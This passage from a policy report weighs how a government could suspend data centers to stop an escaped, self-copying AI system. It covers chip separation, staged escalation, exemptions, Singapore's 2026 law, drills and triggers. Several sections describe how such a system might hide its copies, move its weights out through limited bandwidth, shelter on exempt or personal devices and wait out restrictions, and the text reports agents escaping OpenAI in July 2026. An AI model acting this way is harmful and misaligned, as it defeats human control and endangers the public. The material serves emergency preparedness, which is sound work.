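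Britain's second delay, in the autumn of 2020, suggests that better monitoring would not be enough to make a government act in time. But ministers in an AI emergency might have much worse information than British ministers had in March 2020. Officials then missed most infections, but they had a test for the virus, a count that rose every day and the example of another country whose outbreak was a few weeks ahead. An AI system might hide its copies, or keep only a few for weeks and then make thousands, and in either case no one could calculate a reliable doubling time.

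Partial restrictions on people also help. If everyone halves their contacts, the virus spreads more slowly, even though many people still catch it. A partial suspension could slow an AI system in the same way by leaving it fewer computers. But if one surviving copy of the system could rebuild the rest, closing 90 percent of the country's data centers might only delay it. Vallance's main lesson from the pandemic was to act earlier, harder and more broadly than one would like. Acting more broadly is risky with data centers, because a suspension that reaches hospitals' servers could itself kill people.

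Governments in 2020 also had examples to follow. China had locked down cities in January, Italy had restricted movement across the country by March 10, and some American cities had closed schools and theaters in the influenza pandemic of 1918. Even so, Britain had no plan for a lockdown. According to UnHerd, the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the Inquiry that the measure was improvised and had no guidelines for when to use it. A government considering a full suspension of data centers would have no foreign example to follow.

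Economic studies of lockdowns could mislead anyone who applied them to data centers. Lockdown orders added relatively little economic loss because frightened customers were already staying home. Few bank customers would stop using their accounts because of a rumor about an escaped AI system, and few firms would switch off working servers, so a suspension order would itself cause most of the economic loss. The public would also help less than it did in the pandemic, when people slowed the virus by changing their behavior before any order required it.

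Speed could be the largest difference. British ministers had weeks to change their minds, but an AI system that doubled its copies every hour would grow from one copy to about 1,000 in ten hours. If only 1,000 computers within its reach were powerful enough to run it, its spread would then stop. Most of the benefit of acting early would be gone before a cabinet could meet. Waiting another day would add few copies, although the existing ones could do more damage in that time.

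Hallett investigated a warning that had turned out to be true. By mid-March 2020, Italy had recorded more than 1,000 deaths, and the main uncertainty was how quickly Britain would follow. Officials who hear that an AI system has escaped may have no comparable case to look at. On the first day, they might not be able to tell whether they are in the position of British ministers in 2020 or of the American officials who prepared in 1976 for a swine flu pandemic that never came.

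## How a suspension could be made less costly

A government can make a future suspension less costly by planning how to limit its scope, protect essential services and restart data centers quickly. These preparations also affect when it should act, because it needs less evidence to justify a less costly suspension. Most are only proposals, with no published cost estimates.

### Separating AI chips from other computing

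A government can stop only the AI chips in a building if they can be switched off without also stopping, for example, a payment company's computers there. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping all other computing out of AI data centers, so that authorities can inspect and enforce rules on AI without affecting anything else. Inspectors might, for example, judge what the chips are doing from the site's electricity use, which would be impossible if other machines that use a lot of power shared the supply. They rate the feasibility of separation as high and expect it to take one to two years, but these are rough judgments, and they did not test the idea or estimate its cost.

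Separating AI chips from other machines is easiest in new buildings. In an existing one, the operator could give AI chips their own power circuits, cooling and network connections, but might have to shut down parts of the site to install them. A colocation company would also have to find out which tenants use AI chips and persuade them to move their machines. Requiring separation only at new sites would be cheaper, but it would leave many mixed buildings in use for years.

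Cloud customers would lose some of the convenience of having a model next to their data. Running the model in a building 50 kilometers away would add about half a millisecond to each exchange, the time light takes to travel there and back through fiber. Chatbot users would not notice, but a company that constantly moves large amounts of data between its storage and its AI chips might need expensive extra links.

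Even with complete separation, an AI-only suspension might not stop a small system, because ordinary processors can run small AI models slowly.

### Comparing a full and an AI-only suspension

Losing every cloud region that British firms use for a week might cost between £3.5 billion and £56 billion of GDP, and West's formula gives £18 billion. Nobody has measured how much of that loss would remain if only AI chips stopped. The ONS surveys offer a rough guide: about 3.5 percent of British firms with at least 10 employees use AI extensively, and 18 percent use language models. If the loss is proportional to these shares, the results are:

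| Estimate for the full suspension | Full suspension | AI only, 3.5% of the loss | AI only, 18% of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | £3.5 billion | £0.1 billion | £0.6 billion |
| West's formula | £18 billion | £0.6 billion | £3.2 billion |
| Upper bound | £56 billion | £2 billion | £10 billion |

The 18 percent column probably overstates the loss for most firms that use language models, because it assumes that losing AI would hurt them as much as losing all their computing. But large firms use AI more than small ones and produce more, so counting all firms equally could understate the loss. The AI share will also rise as more companies build models into their software.

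A country could use these figures to estimate how much it might reasonably pay for separation. Under West's formula, with the 18 percent share, an AI-only suspension saves about £15 billion. If the chance of needing a suspension is 1 percent a year, that saving is worth an average of £150 million a year. Separation could be worth more, because it would also keep hospital records and welfare payments available.

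### Starting with a narrow suspension

A government could begin with the smallest suspension that might work and widen it if the danger continued. Gruetzemacher would require approval from a higher level of government for each more severe step. The conditions for widening could be written down beforehand, as in this invented example:

| Evidence | Action | Widen the suspension if |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent is acting outside its developer's control at a known site | Withdraw the model and disconnect the site | The activity continues after six hours |
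| Copies are running at several known sites | Stop the AI chips at those sites | A copy appears anywhere else |
| Copies are spreading from unknown sites | Stop all AI chips in the country | Attacks continue from ordinary servers |
| The system is running on ordinary servers and disabling essential services | Suspend whole facilities | |

This approach avoids a large loss when a small step is enough, but it gives the AI system time to react. A system that doubled its copies every hour would have 64 times as many after the six-hour wait in the first row. Gruetzemacher doubts that a government would often need to close only two or three data centers, so some of the middle steps might rarely be useful. Officials could reduce the delay by preparing the next step while they carry out the current one.

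The measure in the first row would not have worked against the agents that escaped from OpenAI in July 2026, because nobody traced them to their developer for four days. A plan therefore needs a first step that works when the developer is unknown, such as disconnecting the computers the agents have entered.

Limiting the connections between AI chips would be less disruptive than switching the chips off. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips that communicate quickly with one another but very slowly with other groups. For a large model that Meta released in 2024, they estimate that each group would need to exchange about 131 gigabytes a second during ordinary training but receive only about 85 kilobytes a second when answering users. A tight limit on communication between groups could therefore stop most large training runs while people continued to use existing models.

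The same limit would slow an escape. At 1 megabit a second, one of the speeds that Scher and Thiergart mention, copying the example model's 405 billion weights out of one group would take about 75 days. Compressing the weights to one bit each, which early research suggests may be possible, would cut that to less than five days. A hundred groups that each sent a different part of the compressed weights could finish in little more than an hour, so the limit would have to apply to the whole building. It would not affect copies that had already left.

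Protecting an AI system's weights beforehand would make a narrow suspension more likely to succeed. If the system cannot copy its weights out of one data center, closing that data center may be enough. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments strengthen this protection in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

### Exempting essential services

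Exemptions could prevent many of the deaths and missed payments that a full suspension might cause. A government might exempt hospital records, emergency calls, payments and the control systems for water and power. It would also have to exempt every system these services depend on. If a card payment relied on four companies' systems, and each had a 95 percent chance of working under the exemption, the payment would have about an 81 percent chance of going through.

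Exemptions could also let an escaped AI system keep running. It might already be on a hospital's servers or move there once other computers were shut down, and it could use a published list of exemptions to find exempt sites. The government could require exempt sites to contain no AI chips, run only approved programs and connect only to listed computers. Barnett and colleagues consider a similar choice after an emergency, when authorities could either shut off all AI chips or permit verified work. Checking thousands of hospital and bank programs would take time, so it would have to begin before a crisis.

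Companies would also compete for exemptions. Most could name a customer who would suffer without their services, and those denied an exemption might complain of favoritism. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, warns of a similar problem between countries, where different monitoring rules for different sites could weaken an agreement if members thought the rules unfair.

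Fallbacks such as paper records and stocks of medicine avoid these problems because they leave no servers running. Gruetzemacher gives priority to food, medicines and backup power. But a country has to pay for fallbacks every year, even if it never orders a suspension. Only 28 of the 647 South Korean systems that went offline in 2025 had standby servers.

### Singapore's data center law

Singapore passed a law on October 7, 2026, that requires large data centers and cloud companies to prepare for disruptions. Its digital economy accounted for 19.3 percent of GDP in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026). In October 2023, a cooling failure at one data center disrupted major banks for more than 12 hours and caused 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions to fail, according to MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure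 Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026).

Singapore's resilience rules apply to data centers that can supply at least 10 megawatts to their computing equipment and to cloud companies that earn at least S$100 million a year from users in the country. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centers are large enough to be covered. Data center operators and cloud companies under the rules must have plans to continue and restore services, and must report serious disruptions. The regulator can fine them up to S$1 million or 10 percent of their turnover in Singapore.

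The law could reduce knock-on losses, but it was written for fires, floods and power cuts, not for the loss of every domestic site at once. The detailed rules are still being written, so the government could still require plans for such a loss. The resilience rules exclude data centers that a company uses only for its own purposes, so they might not cover a site where a developer tests unreleased models.

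The emergency power in the Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), as introduced in September, would be of little use for ordering a suspension because its purpose is to keep services running. It lets a minister order action against a serious and imminent threat to the country that arises from a threat to continuous service. The minister might use it to remove an AI system that was disabling a cloud company. The regulator can separately suspend a company's license for up to a year, but no sooner than 14 days after serving the order.

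Under the bill, people who follow an emergency direction in good faith face no civil or criminal liability. Similar protection in a shutdown law might make data center operators elsewhere less afraid that customers would sue them for obeying a shutdown order.

Singapore's preparations also have costs. Lee reported that members of Parliament asked whether the rules would drive investment to neighboring countries and who would help older data centers pay for upgrades. The government replied that clear rules give investors certainty. The rules have not yet produced results that would support either side.

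### Rehearsing the shutdown and restart

Rehearsals mainly reduce the cost of restarting. Suppose a suspension lasts two days and services return at a steady rate over the next ten. The country loses two days of service during the suspension and the equivalent of five more during the recovery, for a total of seven. If rehearsals halved the recovery time, the total would fall to four and a half days.

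Existing exercises test only parts of this process. In RAND's exercises, participants play senior American security officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis. They practice making the decision but do not practice restarting a data center. The safety framework of NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also develops AI models, includes regular safety drills and the withdrawal of dangerous models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 75 percent for its incident-handling procedures, based on what the framework describes rather than on performance in drills.

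A realistic drill would switch off part of a working data center, as South Korea's nuclear power company does at its headquarters. NC12 might have led British operators to do the same. Such a drill would interrupt service for some customers and could damage equipment, so operators would probably start with one room at a quiet time. A successful drill in one room would not show whether a whole country's data centers could restart, because the other rooms would still be working.

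Gruetzemacher recommends that computers restart in a "safe mode", with limited functions, while engineers check that the danger has gone. Ordinary servers could return first and AI chips last, which would be easier if the two were already separate. The AI chips might be off for a long time. According to the draft treaty, they would probably have to stay off until better monitoring technology is ready, unless people on site monitored them constantly.

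A time limit could stop an emergency suspension from becoming permanent. The order might expire after three days unless ministers renewed it, with a judge or a parliamentary committee reviewing the evidence each time. This would protect companies and the public from a government unwilling to admit a false alarm.

But a deadline could end a suspension too early. Gruetzemacher argues that each step against a hostile system should stay in place until officials have confirmed that the threat is gone, because otherwise it may return when the servers are turned back on. He imagines a system that hides pieces of itself on people's devices and a program that watches the news for signs that restrictions are ending. Officials might never be able to prove that no pieces remained. The law could set no final date but require them to show at each renewal what they had checked and what they still needed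 to learn.

### Agreeing on the evidence in advance

If officials agree beforehand on what evidence would justify a suspension, they can spend the first hours checking whether they have it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) call for emergency plans that are easy to put into action, and warn that vague definitions of loss of control could lead people to cry wolf and miss real warning signs. They grade incidents by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to stop:

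- **Deviation** causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

A wide suspension would be excessive for a deviation and too late for a strict loss of control, so the trigger for one has to identify the middle category early. The categories do not provide an exact threshold, because Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a rough measure of both harm and persistence, and they describe the boundaries as approximate.

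Gruetzemacher suggests a more definite rule: a government should take a step once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the step would. This keeps the response proportionate, but the response could come too late. If an AI-only suspension costs £3.2 billion and the damage starts at £10 million and doubles every day, the government would wait more than eight days to suspend. British advisers made a similar mistake in March 2020 when they proposed triggers based on patients already in intensive care. A trigger based on the damage officials expect would allow earlier action, though they would have to agree on a forecast.

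Barnett and colleagues propose triggers based on what a model can do, such as copying itself without human help. Developers could test for this ability before any damage occurred, but a model that has it may never use it. A positive test might justify stronger security or a halt to training, but suspending running systems would require evidence that the model was actually spreading. Barnett and colleagues judge that capability thresholds would still take significant work to put into practice.

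China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing gives officials a reason to prepare, but it does not specify when to switch anything off.

### The risks of a cheap switch

A government that can stop AI chips with little economic or political damage may be tempted to do so for other reasons. Governments have already shut off the internet during protests and elections, and being able to turn off hosted models quickly could help them silence critics or punish a company. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the controls they propose would greatly expand government authority, but argue that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require more intrusive measures.

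Requiring two independent officials to approve a shutdown and publishing the reasons soon afterward would both make misuse harder. However, a second official might be unreachable in an emergency, and published evidence could help the escaped system.

Criminals or a hostile state might also attack the switch. Gruetzemacher wants automatic shutdown devices to disconnect the AI system if they are damaged, so that the system cannot keep running by breaking them. The same design would let an attacker cause an outage by damaging the device. He thinks automatic devices are generally unsuitable for the widest shutdowns, because a false alarm would do too much harm.

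A cheaper suspension would also lead to more false alarms. In the earlier example, where a full suspension cost 2 percent of GDP, the government needed an 8 percent probability of real danger to justify it. If an AI-only suspension cost 18 percent as much and worked equally well, the threshold would fall to about 1.4 percent. A government that suspended AI chips every time the probability reached 2 percent would be wrong 49 times out of 50. Those 50 suspensions would cost 18 percent of GDP in total and prevent one loss of 25 percent, so the policy would be worthwhile by this calculation. But the public might stop supporting it after the third or fourth false alarm, and firms might move their work to models hosted abroad, which the government could not suspend.
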